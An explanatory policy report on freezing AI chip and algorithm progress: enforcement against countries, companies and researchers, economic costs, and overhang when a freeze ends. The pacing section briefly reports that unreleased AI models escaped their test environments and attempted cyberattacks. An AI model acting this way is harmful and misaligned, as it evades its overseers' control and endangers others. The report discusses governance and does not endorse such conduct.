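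These controls would work best on hardware. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI's team thinks outsiders would be virtually unable to make state-of-the-art AI chips. The team concedes that outsiders' research could in theory cancel the coalition's computing advantage, but expects this to take many years. Measured rates of algorithmic progress make that estimate less reassuring, though an outsider with few chips might progress more slowly than companies do now.

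The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries respond to a dangerous weapons programme. Sanctions made North Korea's nuclear programme expensive, and sabotage repeatedly disrupted Iran's, but North Korea still built the bomb. That precedent is discouraging if, as the team believes, a single superintelligence could be worse than a nuclear war.

Companies face a different temptation, because they could keep the profits from a more capable AI while others bear most of the harm it might cause. A company in a member country also pays for inspections that its foreign rivals avoid. MIRI's team expects such companies to lobby their governments against joining, and worries that even cautious companies would do the same if their competitors stayed outside. Import bans would protect these companies only in members' markets.

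A company is easier to deter than a government in some ways. It has offices, bank accounts and customers that its government can reach, and many of its employees would know about a large secret project. But inspectors depend on the home government's help, and that government might protect the company if it benefited from the violation.

Researchers need the least equipment to cheat, and they can take their knowledge to another country. MIRI's team warns that even a few who moved to a country outside the agreement could greatly strengthen its AI programme. The team would ban the research itself and discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries. A chip engineer who moves abroad still needs machines, parts and years of work before producing anything, while an AI researcher may need only an existing computer cluster.

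Some researchers would also break the rules for reasons other than money, such as curiosity, recognition or a belief that the rules were wrong, so paid work in safer fields would not satisfy all of them. A small research group has good odds of staying hidden, according to the formula, so governments would have to persuade most researchers that the freeze was justified rather than rely on inspections alone.

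### The politics of pacing in 2026

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) links these calls to incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Supporters call this "pacing", a term that the letter *Pacing the Frontier* helped to spread. Pacing means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and it does not require freezing chips or algorithms.

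Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown that same weekend, saying America had to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit they could verify. Meanwhile, at a summit in New Delhi, Chinese president Xi Jinping was promoting a China-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing countries, which would make AI less scarce.

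Trump and Xi were due to meet soon afterwards, and the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged them to use the meeting to allow more time for work on AI control.

A government could also slow its own companies without a foreign partner. *America First*, an online essay, raises this possibility for the United States on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Inspections would be simpler because one government would have legal power over all the companies involved. But the policy would become harder to defend as Chinese companies caught up.

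People disagree about whether China would accept a joint limit. Plan A describes this as plausible, partly because China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Both could be right, depending on the terms. Plan A would let Chinese and American companies advance to the same capability limit, whereas a freeze on existing fabs would preserve the lead of TSMC and its customers.

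Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to throttle China if it refuses a mutual deal. Trade in advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the obvious target, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply. In the game above, such a threat would lower the benefit of staying outside an agreement. The United States would also have to offer to stop the throttling if China complied, or China would have no reason to sign.

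The threat also has to be credible, because China would have little reason to make concessions while it could hope to get the chips anyway. Smuggling and the new US willingness to consider H200 sales both weaken the threat. At the start of December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US policy as undecided between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing. Broader restrictions would hurt American companies too. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that cutting all economic ties would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

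## What a hardware freeze would cost the wider economy

A freeze would cost more than lost sales, because cheaper computing also makes the industries that buy it more productive. The size of the loss depends on whether governments stop progress in all leading-edge chips, stop it only in AI chips, or remove existing AI chips and fabs. A freeze on all leading-edge chips would slow growth slightly across the economy for as long as it lasted. If only AI chips were frozen, the main loss would be what better AI might have contributed. Removing existing capacity would also destroy working machines and the savings invested in them.

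### What growth accounting credits to chips

Economists use growth accounting to divide economic growth into its sources. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, use this version:

growth in output per hour = sum of (income share × growth in capital per hour) + change in labour quality + productivity growth

They calculate the first term separately for computers, software, communication equipment and all other capital. The income share of each kind of capital is the part of total income that goes to its owners. If computers have an income share of 1% and computing capital per hour of work grows 12% a year, computers add 0.12 percentage points to growth. Labour quality covers changes in the workforce, such as more education. Productivity growth is what remains after subtracting the other terms.

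Better chips raise labour productivity in two ways. Companies that buy faster computers have more capital per worker, and chipmakers produce more computing power with the same labour and materials. A country without a chip industry gets only the first benefit.

Both effects were large in the 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making computers and using information technology explained about two-thirds of that decade's one-percentage-point rise in US productivity growth. A year later, Dale Jorgenson drew economists' attention to faster progress in chips, with new generations arriving every two years instead of every three. Byrne and colleagues found that information technology added 0.64 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 2004 to 2012. This was well below its contribution from 1995 to 2004 but still over a third of the total growth.

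The US economy grew 2.33% a year from 1997 to 2024, according to the newest official figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) attributes 0.12 percentage points of this growth to computer hardware and 0.10 to communication equipment. Rising productivity among makers of computers and electronics added another 0.17 points. That was over a quarter of all productivity growth, from an industry with about 1.5% of the economy's output. Together, the three contributions come to 0.39 points, or about a sixth of growth. According to a Cato Institute publication on the growth slowdown, a small group of technology producers has been responsible for most productivity growth since the 1970s.

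A freeze would not eliminate all 0.39 points, because companies could still buy more of the existing chips. But the sum leaves out software, which added another 0.20 points and partly depends on faster hardware.

The contribution has also shrunk, with computer hardware and communication equipment together adding only 0.10 points a year from 2021 to 2024. Azar, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offered an explanation in 2022. He used data on product weights to estimate when electronics became small enough to fit into other industries' products, and how much those new combinations raised productivity. He estimated that miniaturisation explained about 12% of US productivity gains between 1960 and 2020, but almost none after the mid-2000s, when nearly every industry already used electronics. If he is right, a freeze would now cost very little. But his method measures only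 the benefit of making electronics smaller and lighter, so it has little bearing on AI chips in data centres, which don't have to fit inside a car or a camera.

Official statistics may also understate recent progress in chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that the price of a processor of given quality fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell 8% a year. Over five years, those rates compound to falls of 94% and 34%. If statisticians miss an improvement in chips, they may attribute it to the industries that use them, or leave it out of the statistics altogether.

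In 2013 the same economists projected that US output per hour would grow 1.80% a year, or 2.47% if information technology improved somewhat faster. In the faster case, chip prices fell only six percentage points a year faster. Much of the 0.67-point gap comes from their assumption that faster progress in computing also speeds up innovation elsewhere. If that assumption is right, a freeze could slow growth by more than the industry's direct contribution.

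### Twenty years of slightly slower growth

Suppose that the economy would grow 2.3% a year without a freeze and 2.1% a year with one. After 20 years, the frozen economy produces

(1.021 ÷ 1.023)^20 = 0.962

of what it would have produced otherwise, or about 4% less. In a US economy of roughly $32 trillion, a gap of that size is worth about $1.2 trillion a year. People would still be about 50% richer in total output than at the start, so they might not notice what they had lost.

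| Growth lost each year | Basis | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Contribution of computer and communication equipment, 2021–24 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 points | The example above | 1.9% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.4 points | Making and using this equipment, 1997–2024 | 3.8% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.7 points | Gap between the two projections of 2013 | 6.6% | 12.8% | 29.1% |

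The table assumes that the full loss begins at once, but it would build up over several years as companies replaced old computers with the best ones still allowed. The freeze's length matters as much as the yearly loss. Losing 0.2 points a year for 50 years adds up to more than losing 0.4 points a year for 20 years.

### When processors stopped getting faster

The closest thing to a test of a hardware freeze is the slowdown in processor gains that began around 2005, after Dennard scaling ended. In 2002 Intel had expected its processors to reach 10 billion cycles a second, but heat held them to between 3 and 4 billion, and the company turned to chips with several cores. Software runs faster on such a chip only if it can divide its work between the cores, and most programs at the time could not do this well. On one set of standard tests, yearly gains in processor performance fell from 52% to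 about 22%.

In *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), Neil Thompson of MIT concluded that companies with unsuitable software gained much less from later chips. In an early draft, he compared Swedish companies from 2001 to 2007. A market research firm had recorded which kinds of software they used, and computer scientists rated how well each kind divided its work.

Before 2005, companies with suitable software were no more productive than the rest. Afterwards, their productivity grew 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation increase in their software's suitability. Reverse causation is unlikely, because the change surprised even Intel and companies had chosen their software for other reasons. Thompson also ran the same comparison on the years before the change and found no effect.

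These figures compare one company with another, so they do not translate directly into a loss for the whole economy. The data show which programs a company had, but not how much it used them. Only about a fifth of the roughly 300 computer scientists surveyed replied. Still, the study is good evidence that ordinary businesses benefit when their computers get faster.

Companies might adapt to a freeze by rewriting their software to run faster. The film studio DreamWorks rewrote much of its animation software in 2008 and made it 70% faster overall. Companies that had relied on new hardware to speed up old programs would have more reason to do such work. But rewriting is expensive, and each program has only so much waste to remove.

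### Weather, oil and proteins

Some fields depend on computing much more than the average business does. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five of them:

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
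| Offshore oil exploration at BP | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |

In all five fields, steady progress requires exponential growth in computing. Weather forecasting programs, for example, divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the blocks affect one another, so halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. The US weather agency's computing power grew 48% a year from 1956 to 2017, or tenfold about every six years, and the error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

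If that growth stopped for 20 years, forecasters would miss out on a further improvement of about 1.1°F. They could buy more of the same computers instead, but each additional 0.33°F would cost ten times as much as the last. Weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy by one estimate, so some of that spending might be worthwhile, but it could not continue for long.

The evidence is uneven. The protein result rests on five data points, and the oil result on a single company, because the records of three others were too thin or unreliable. Better algorithms arrived in the same years as faster computers, which makes their effects hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues note that forecasters have tested the effect of computing power directly by giving the same program more computing time. But they also report that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's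 level on a 1994 personal computer. A hardware freeze would therefore slow progress in these fields without stopping it, as long as the freeze didn't also restrict their algorithms.

### Freezing only AI chips

Phones, laptops and ordinary servers could keep improving if governments froze only AI chips. Most of the losses in the growth table would then disappear, and the main cost would be whatever better AI would have added to the economy.

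Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's contribution to US productivity has been small so far. They found that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion. Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total productivity grew only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard companies worked their existing staff and equipment. However, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that AI was already making a large contribution, because technology companies were producing more with fewer staff (Fortune, 2026).

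Economists at the bank BMO report that most private forecasters expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Anthropic estimates 1.0 to 1.2 points. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in a high figure. If a freeze eliminated the whole gain for ten years, output would be 1% to 3% lower at the end of that period on most private forecasts and 9% to 11% lower on Anthropic's. AI that could do most human work would add far more than either forecast. If a freeze meant to prevent such AI succeeded, it would avoid the danger but also lose that benefit.

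Freezing chips alone would cost the economy less than these totals, at least at first. Companies could keep using current models, which many have barely started to do. Better algorithms would continue to make AI cheaper unless governments restricted those too.

A freeze on AI chips would hurt some scientific research, since researchers run protein models and many simulations on the same GPUs, though governments could reserve some chips for approved research. Buyers of ordinary electronics might gain if governments also limited the number of AI chips. Carollo and colleagues report that data centres have driven up the price of memory, and lower demand from AI companies would leave more of it for phones and laptops.

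### The building boom

AI companies now spend so much that any freeze would be expensive for someone. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data centre campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Planned US projects would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of national output a year, a larger share than the country spent during its canal, railway or electrification booms. Five large technology companies expect to invest over $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time exceeds the cash their businesses bring in.

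Building data centres has added much less to US output than it cost, because most of the equipment is imported and imports do not add to gross domestic product (GDP). Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that this building has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The boom has also raised share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more. Including this effect, Furman puts the increase in GDP at 0.6% and the fall in unemployment at 0.3 percentage points.

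Other figures look larger because they measure contributions to GDP growth. Fortune (2025) reports Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. But he added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth in other industries. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve estimate that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to the annualized growth rate in the first quarter of 2026. One quarter at that rate raises GDP by only about 0.2%.

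If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, Furman's model implies roughly the same effects in reverse, but faster. Output would fall by about 0.6%, a serious shock but smaller than a typical recession. This estimate comes from one model, and it leaves out any productivity that companies gain from using the data centres, as well as the effects of a financial crisis. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how developers increasingly finance data centres through private loans, leases and separate companies whose debts are hard to see. If a freeze suddenly made those projects worthless, lenders could lose heavily.

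A freeze on chip technology alone need not have this effect, because companies could keep building data centres with current chips. It might reassure some lenders, who now worry that new chips will make the old ones obsolete before borrowers have repaid their loans. A limit on the number of chips would stop much of the construction.

Much of the harm would fall outside the United States. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) points out that American imports of data centre hardware raise exports and growth in the countries that supply it. Taiwan depends on TSMC's fabs, South Korea has two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands has ASML. A ban on new lithography machines would eliminate about three-quarters of ASML's sales, or roughly €25 billion a year at the 2025 level, leaving only servicing and upgrades.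 A freeze would need the approval of these countries, even though it would hurt their economies more than most.

### More electricity for each gain

If chips stop becoming more efficient, the world's electricity supply must grow in step with its computing. Suppose a company has one gigawatt of data centres and wants ten times as much computing in five years. If AI chips kept becoming 40% more efficient each year, as they have recently, efficiency would rise 5.4-fold, and the company would need about 1.9 gigawatts once it had replaced its old chips, compared with ten gigawatts under a freeze.

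At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 8.1 gigawatts would cost about $7 billion a year if the chips ran constantly. The buildings and power equipment would cost about $14 billion per gigawatt by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, or some $110 billion for the whole addition. The company would also have to buy many more chips.

Electricity for data centers is already hard to get. The planned US data centers would use as much electricity as all American homes do now. If chips stopped improving, the same power stations would support less than a fifth of the computing they could after five more years of progress.

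Companies would respond to these costs by buying less computing, so total electricity use might rise or fall. Governments that wanted scarcity might welcome the extra cost, but hospitals, universities and phone networks would also pay more unless the freeze applied only to AI chips.

### Removing chips and fabs

Krueger's proposal to dismantle the AI chip supply chain would cost the most in the short run. The country would lose the services of existing data centres as well as the construction boom. Furman's 0.6% covers only the lost demand, so this proposal would cost at least that much. One supporter in the discussion of Plan A expected a huge stock market crash but little harm outside the AI industry.

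The cost to the wider economy depends on which fabs close. If governments closed every fab with EUV machines, older fabs would have to make slower processors and memory for phones and laptops, and they would need years to add capacity. If governments instead let the advanced fabs make ordinary processors, most consumers would be much better off, but inspectors would have to check that no fab went back to making AI chips.

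Krueger's claim that consumers would lose little has some support, since Azar's results suggest that small electronics have already brought most of their benefit, and a five-year-old laptop still handles ordinary work. But consumers also benefit from computers they never see. About 96% of Americans rely, directly or through apps, on government weather forecasts produced by supercomputers. Byrne and colleagues list medical devices, navigation equipment and industrial controls among the products that probably improve as chips do, though official price statistics rarely show it. One critic told Krueger that medicine, finance and scientific research need computing as much as a city needs water. A defender replied that the proposal is meant to stop dangerous AI, not shut down all computers. The critic's objection is much stronger against closing every advanced fab than against removing only AI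 chips.

### Who would pay

Krueger would compensate the companies that governments closed. Investment by the five technology companies that Van Nieuwerburgh follows gives a rough idea of the bill. They invested over $400 billion in 2025 and plan to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of the two-year total goes on computing equipment, buying that equipment at cost would take about $800 billion, or 2.5% of a year's US output. This estimate includes some equipment unrelated to AI, but it leaves out other companies, older chips and the fabs.

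Shareholders would ask for much more compensation, because a company's market value includes the profits they expect from future chips. Governments could refuse to pay for those profits, as they often do when a new safety law ends a business. But companies that expected to lose most of their value would fight the freeze harder. A compromise might repay lenders, support workers and cover the cost of machines, without paying for expected growth.

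Compensating companies for a freeze would shift the cost from shareholders to taxpayers, and the country would still lose whatever the machines would have produced. Some of the money would also have to go to Taiwan, because no freeze would work unless its fabs took part. American taxpayers might accept that less readily than payments to American companies.

If companies expected governments to repay the full cost of any chip, they could keep buying chips without risk until the freeze began. Governments could prevent this by paying only for equipment that companies owned before a fixed date.

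A buyback of hidden chips would depend on their owners coming forward. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100s into China, which would cost about $17 billion to buy back at $26,000 each. Even twice that would be cheap compared with a failed freeze. But an offer above the market price would also give smugglers and secret manufacturers a reason to supply more chips, so it would have to be brief.

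### Slower growth and lost lives

*Slowing Moore's Law* warns that poverty kills, and so does any delay in economic growth. Richer countries can afford better hospitals, cleaner water and safer roads. The essay doesn't estimate how many people would die, but the earlier example shows how one might. Suppose one extra person dies for every $50 million of lost income, a figure invented for illustration. By the end of two decades, a US loss of $1.2 trillion a year would then mean 24,000 extra deaths a year. The same loss could kill many more people in poorer countries, where small sums pay for basic medicine and food.

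A supporter of a freeze can answer that a catastrophe might kill all eight billion people. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe in a given year by only 0.0003 percentage points would prevent 24,000 expected deaths. Even if the worldwide toll of slower growth were 100 times higher, a cut of 0.03 points would offset it.

The economic losses are justified only if the freeze reduces the risk of catastrophe. A freeze that only delayed the catastrophe would give people some extra years, while one that collapsed early could do the economic damage with almost no benefit. Gwern also noted that many business plans assume another ten to thirty years of Moore's law, so a sudden halt would do more damage than one that companies had time to prepare for. Faster computing may also save lives directly, through new drugs and better storm warnings. The case for accepting these losses is therefore strongest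 for a narrow freeze on AI chips, which would leave most other uses of computing unaffected.

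## What happens when a freeze ends or collapses

A freeze could end because governments decide that it has done its job, because a law expires, or because a country walks out. Developers could then use whatever the freeze had held back, along with anything people had worked out in secret. Overhang is this stored-up capability, which could arrive quickly once the freeze ends. It comes in three forms:

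| What is waiting | Time needed to use it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips, or chips diverted from other work | Days or weeks | Chips fail, or governments destroy them |
| Chip designs and manufacturing processes that nobody has built | About a year in an existing fab, several years if it takes a new one | Engineers leave and suppliers close |
| Methods that nobody has used at scale | Weeks or months | Very little, once someone has written them down |

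AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term more narrowly, for a world where enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone develops the software.

Idle or diverted chips can cause a jump without any secret progress. If the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose collapsed, the owner of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times larger than the agreement allowed in about a month. The same chips could then run 12,500 copies of the new model at once, if each copy needed eight chips.

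### How large the jump could be

Suppose that efficiency would have grown by a factor *r* each year without a freeze, and that a fraction *f* of this progress continues out of sight. Some of it might happen in secret projects and some in permitted research on related subjects. When a freeze of *T* years ends, efficiency jumps by a factor of

*r*^(*f* × *T*)

The table shows the results for a ten-year freeze, assuming that without it algorithms would have improved 3x a year and chips 1.4x a year.

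| | A fifth of progress continues | Half of progress continues | No freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 9x | 243x | about 59,000x |
| Chips | 2x | 5x | 29x |
| Both | 18x | about 1,300x | about 1.7 million x |

A collapse can bring a sudden jump and still leave the world far behind where it would have been. If algorithms had been improving 3x a year before a ten-year freeze, and half of that progress continued in secret, the computing needed for a given capability could suddenly fall by a factor of 243 when the freeze collapsed. That would shock any regulator, but it amounts to only five years of normal progress. At 6x a year, the factor would be about 7,800, and the world would still be five years behind.

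The danger also depends on how quickly developers absorb the hidden progress. If they take *s* years to do so while normal progress resumes, AI improves at

1 + (*f* × *T*) ÷ *s*

times its normal speed. Absorbing five years of hidden progress in one year would make AI improve six times as fast as usual. Over five years, it would only double the speed.

The model probably overstates the jump in algorithms, because a secret group with few chips cannot test its methods in large training runs, where some of those methods would fail. A larger problem is that governments cannot measure *f*, so they would have to decide how to end a freeze without knowing how much progress they had missed.

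### The argument that a pause would backfire

The idea of overhang is older than today's AI. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) considered what would happen if computers kept getting cheaper while the software for human-level intelligence was very hard to write. Once someone wrote that software, people could copy it onto huge amounts of cheap hardware, and AI systems would soon outnumber humans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar argument that year in the book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary, gives Bostrom's basic equation:

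rate of improvement in intelligence = effort ÷ difficulty

If hardware is sitting unused, a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. One member of a reading group objected that if extra hardware were cheap and useful, developers would probably have been using it already. This objection is weaker after a freeze, because the law would have stopped them from using it.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a chapter summary, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad overall. More spare hardware would make an intelligence explosion faster and leave people less time to respond. It would also give a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to care about safety. Bostrom's account therefore counts against pausing software while chips improve, but supports freezing chips.

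In 2023, campaigners called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, replied in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a realistic pause would exclude hardware, because so many industries use GPUs. If hardware price-performance kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement as soon as the pause ended.

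Belrose thought a sudden leap was especially dangerous because researchers make AI safer by trial and error. They test a model, correct its faults and apply what they learn to the next one. During a pause they could study only models at GPT-4's level or below, and afterwards they might have too little time to correct a much stronger model. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since cheaper computing lets them generate more ideas and check more of their own work.

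Ending the pause gradually would help, but Belrose did not think it would solve the problem. The hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Countries outside the pause might also catch up and create pressure to end it quickly.

Belrose's figures assume all hardware progress continues. If governments froze chips too, and only a fifth of the progress continued, the 16-fold gain would shrink to about 1.7-fold. Belrose doubted that governments would agree to this, and also opposed a worldwide pause, arguing that enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny.

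Some estimates of overhang are much too high. In a discussion of the essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, one commenter calculated that a three-year pause could make the next training run effectively 32,000 times larger, assuming that hardware and algorithms each improved 64-fold and spending doubled every year. With the same growth in spending, but price-performance rising 49% a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, the figure is about 700. If algorithms improve 6x a year, it is about 5,700. These are still huge increases, but they assume that everything except the largest training runs continues at full speed.

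### Why developers might not catch up

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would also slow the inputs to later progress. Companies would buy fewer chips, so chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories. Investors would put less money into research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these steps have to happen in order, so developers could not catch up on all of them at once.

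The essay also discusses how much time safety researchers would lose. Suppose that, without a pause, they would have had two years to work with increasingly powerful models before superintelligence arrived. The overhang shortens this period only if developers use it up in less than two years, and according to the essay, they probably couldn't do that in a few months.

Critics pointed out that a pause on training would leave Nvidia with plenty of customers, because it also sells chips for games and for running existing models. One critic thought people would keep entering the field unless they expected the pause to last at least five years. These are good objections to relying on a short training pause to slow chip development, but they matter less if governments stop chip development directly, which the same critic preferred. If a large chip factory opens five years late, the industry cannot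 easily recover the lost time, because such factories take years to build.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extremes: after a freeze, developers might catch up completely with where they would have been, or they might only resume progress at the old rate. He expects something in between, partly because each training run teaches developers how to do the next. A company would do better with a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had already done one of 10^27. It would also have earned money from the earlier model and perhaps used that model to speed up research.

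There is some historical evidence against a full catch-up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while something it depended on kept improving, and progress then jumped back to its old trend. He found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once record-setters put them in cars, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Few people put much money into the record, however, and developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

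Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. A ban also makes investors doubt the technology's future, and skilled people take longer to return than money does. One reader of the AI Impacts survey objected that AI might be different because its main limit could be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The survey is also weak evidence about AI because governments have rarely banned a technology and then fully lifted the ban, so few of its graphs test whether overhang follows a ban.

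Even gradual progress may not be safe. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used overhang in 2023 as a reason to advance AI quickly, but then rushed to build much more computing hardware. It also argues that an AI that at first needs much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let thousands of better AIs run on the same hardware. In that case, using every chip as soon as it became available would not have prevented a sudden change.

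### When people forget how to do it

A freeze can also destroy knowledge. Fogbank is a secret material that the United States used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of how to make Fogbank, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left, as the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009.

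Engineers built a new plant, but the material it produced did not work properly. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the finished product needed an impurity found in the original raw material. Modern purification removed this impurity, and the original workers had never known that it mattered. The problem delayed the programme by at least a year and cost about $69 million, even though the government had money, old samples and a strong reason to succeed.

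The United States stopped making plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, in 1989 and did not certify a new one until 2007. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons exists only in people's judgement. They suggested that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb if designers stopped working and trained no successors.

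Chipmaking probably also depends on knowledge gained through experience. A fab's engineers learn by changing one step and seeing how many chips work, which can take months. That experience starts to disappear if the fab closes, whereas engineers who continue making permitted chips keep most of their skills but learn less about the next process. Closing the fabs would therefore leave a much smaller overhang in chips than only stopping them from improving.

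AI methods are easier to preserve because they are recorded in papers and code. A saved AI model that can write code and run experiments also preserves some of its developers' skills. But people would still lose practical knowledge, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together through a long training run.

The model of overhang can include such losses. If forgotten knowledge sets developers back by *d* years of progress, the jump becomes

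*r*^(*f* × *T* − *d*)

If a fifth of progress continued during a ten-year freeze, losing two years' worth of knowledge would cancel the jump at the end of the freeze. If half continued, the same loss would still leave a 27x jump in algorithms.

### How two research moratoria ended

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The request was voluntary, though AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all such experiments. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. The US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

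The field recovered quickly. Scientists used bacteria to make a human hormone in 1977 and human insulin in 1978. They had kept their laboratories and staff, the basic methods were already public, and companies could see a large market. Officials later relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

A later pause ended much more slowly. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, although officials later let ten continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after creating a new system to review each proposal. By early 2019, reviewers had approved two bird flu projects.

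AI has more in common with recombinant DNA research in the 1970s than with the research paused in 2014, because companies and governments would want to resume work as soon as they could. But we can't learn much from either moratorium about how large an overhang would be, because the 1974 pause was too short to build one up and the 2014 pause covered a small field that depended on government grants. Both suggest that the rules governments adopt when a pause ends strongly affect how quickly work resumes.

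### Who would be ahead after a collapse

Anyone who had secretly continued the research would start with the best methods. In Plan A's scenario, legal AI research has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. If legal methods had stood still for ten years while the secret ones improved by a factor of 243, the secret project could do about 20% more than all the legal projects combined. If only a fifth of the usual progress had continued in secret, it could do less than 5% as much.

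This lead would last only until others learned the methods, so the cheat would have to use its advantage quickly or keep its discoveries secret. The hidden chips would also be old, and many might have failed.

Other kinds of freeze would favour other countries. If governments had destroyed AI chips, a country that had hidden a stockpile would lead at first. If they had only banned large training runs, the owners of the largest data centres would lead. If they had closed the fabs, the advantage would gradually pass to countries that had kept chip engineers working in permitted industries and had saved the machines those engineers needed.

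The navies of the 1930s show how short such a lead can be. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship construction, and its limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan began designing the Yamato, far larger than the treaty allowed, in 1934 and started building it in November 1937, days after the United States began its own first new battleship. Japan's preparation gave it the two most powerful battleships, but American shipyards completed ten new ones by 1944. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one commenter thought that the US navy between the wars might be a partial case of overhang, but argued that international tension affects the size of a navy more than technology does.

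A freeze could also erase the leading company's advantage, even if no one cheats. If the freeze lets rivals train models up to a fixed limit, they can catch up while the leader waits. Stein-Perlman warns that more companies would be close together when the limit ends, which could make the race fiercer.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause with an exception for national security could move AI work into the military. If the pause then collapsed, the armed forces would be ahead, and the public would know little about what they had built.

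### Ending a freeze on purpose

Even supporters of a slowdown expect some freezes to fail. According to one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Plan A expects its treaty to collapse eventually, so it values slower progress mainly because alignment research could get ahead. In the debate over stopping Moore's law, the defender of a freeze also accepted that the rules and the stigma behind them would probably break down at some point. People would then have less time than before, because other sciences would have advanced in the meantime.

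Governments can plan how a freeze ends in several ways:

| Ending | What happens to the overhang | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | It arrives soon after the date | Companies can stockpile chips and ideas in advance |
| Safety condition | It waits until researchers meet the condition | Governments may disagree about whether they have |
| Rising ceiling | It arrives over several years | Hidden methods can make each step larger than planned |
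| Sudden breakdown | Whoever is ready uses it first | Countries may stop sharing information just as a race begins |

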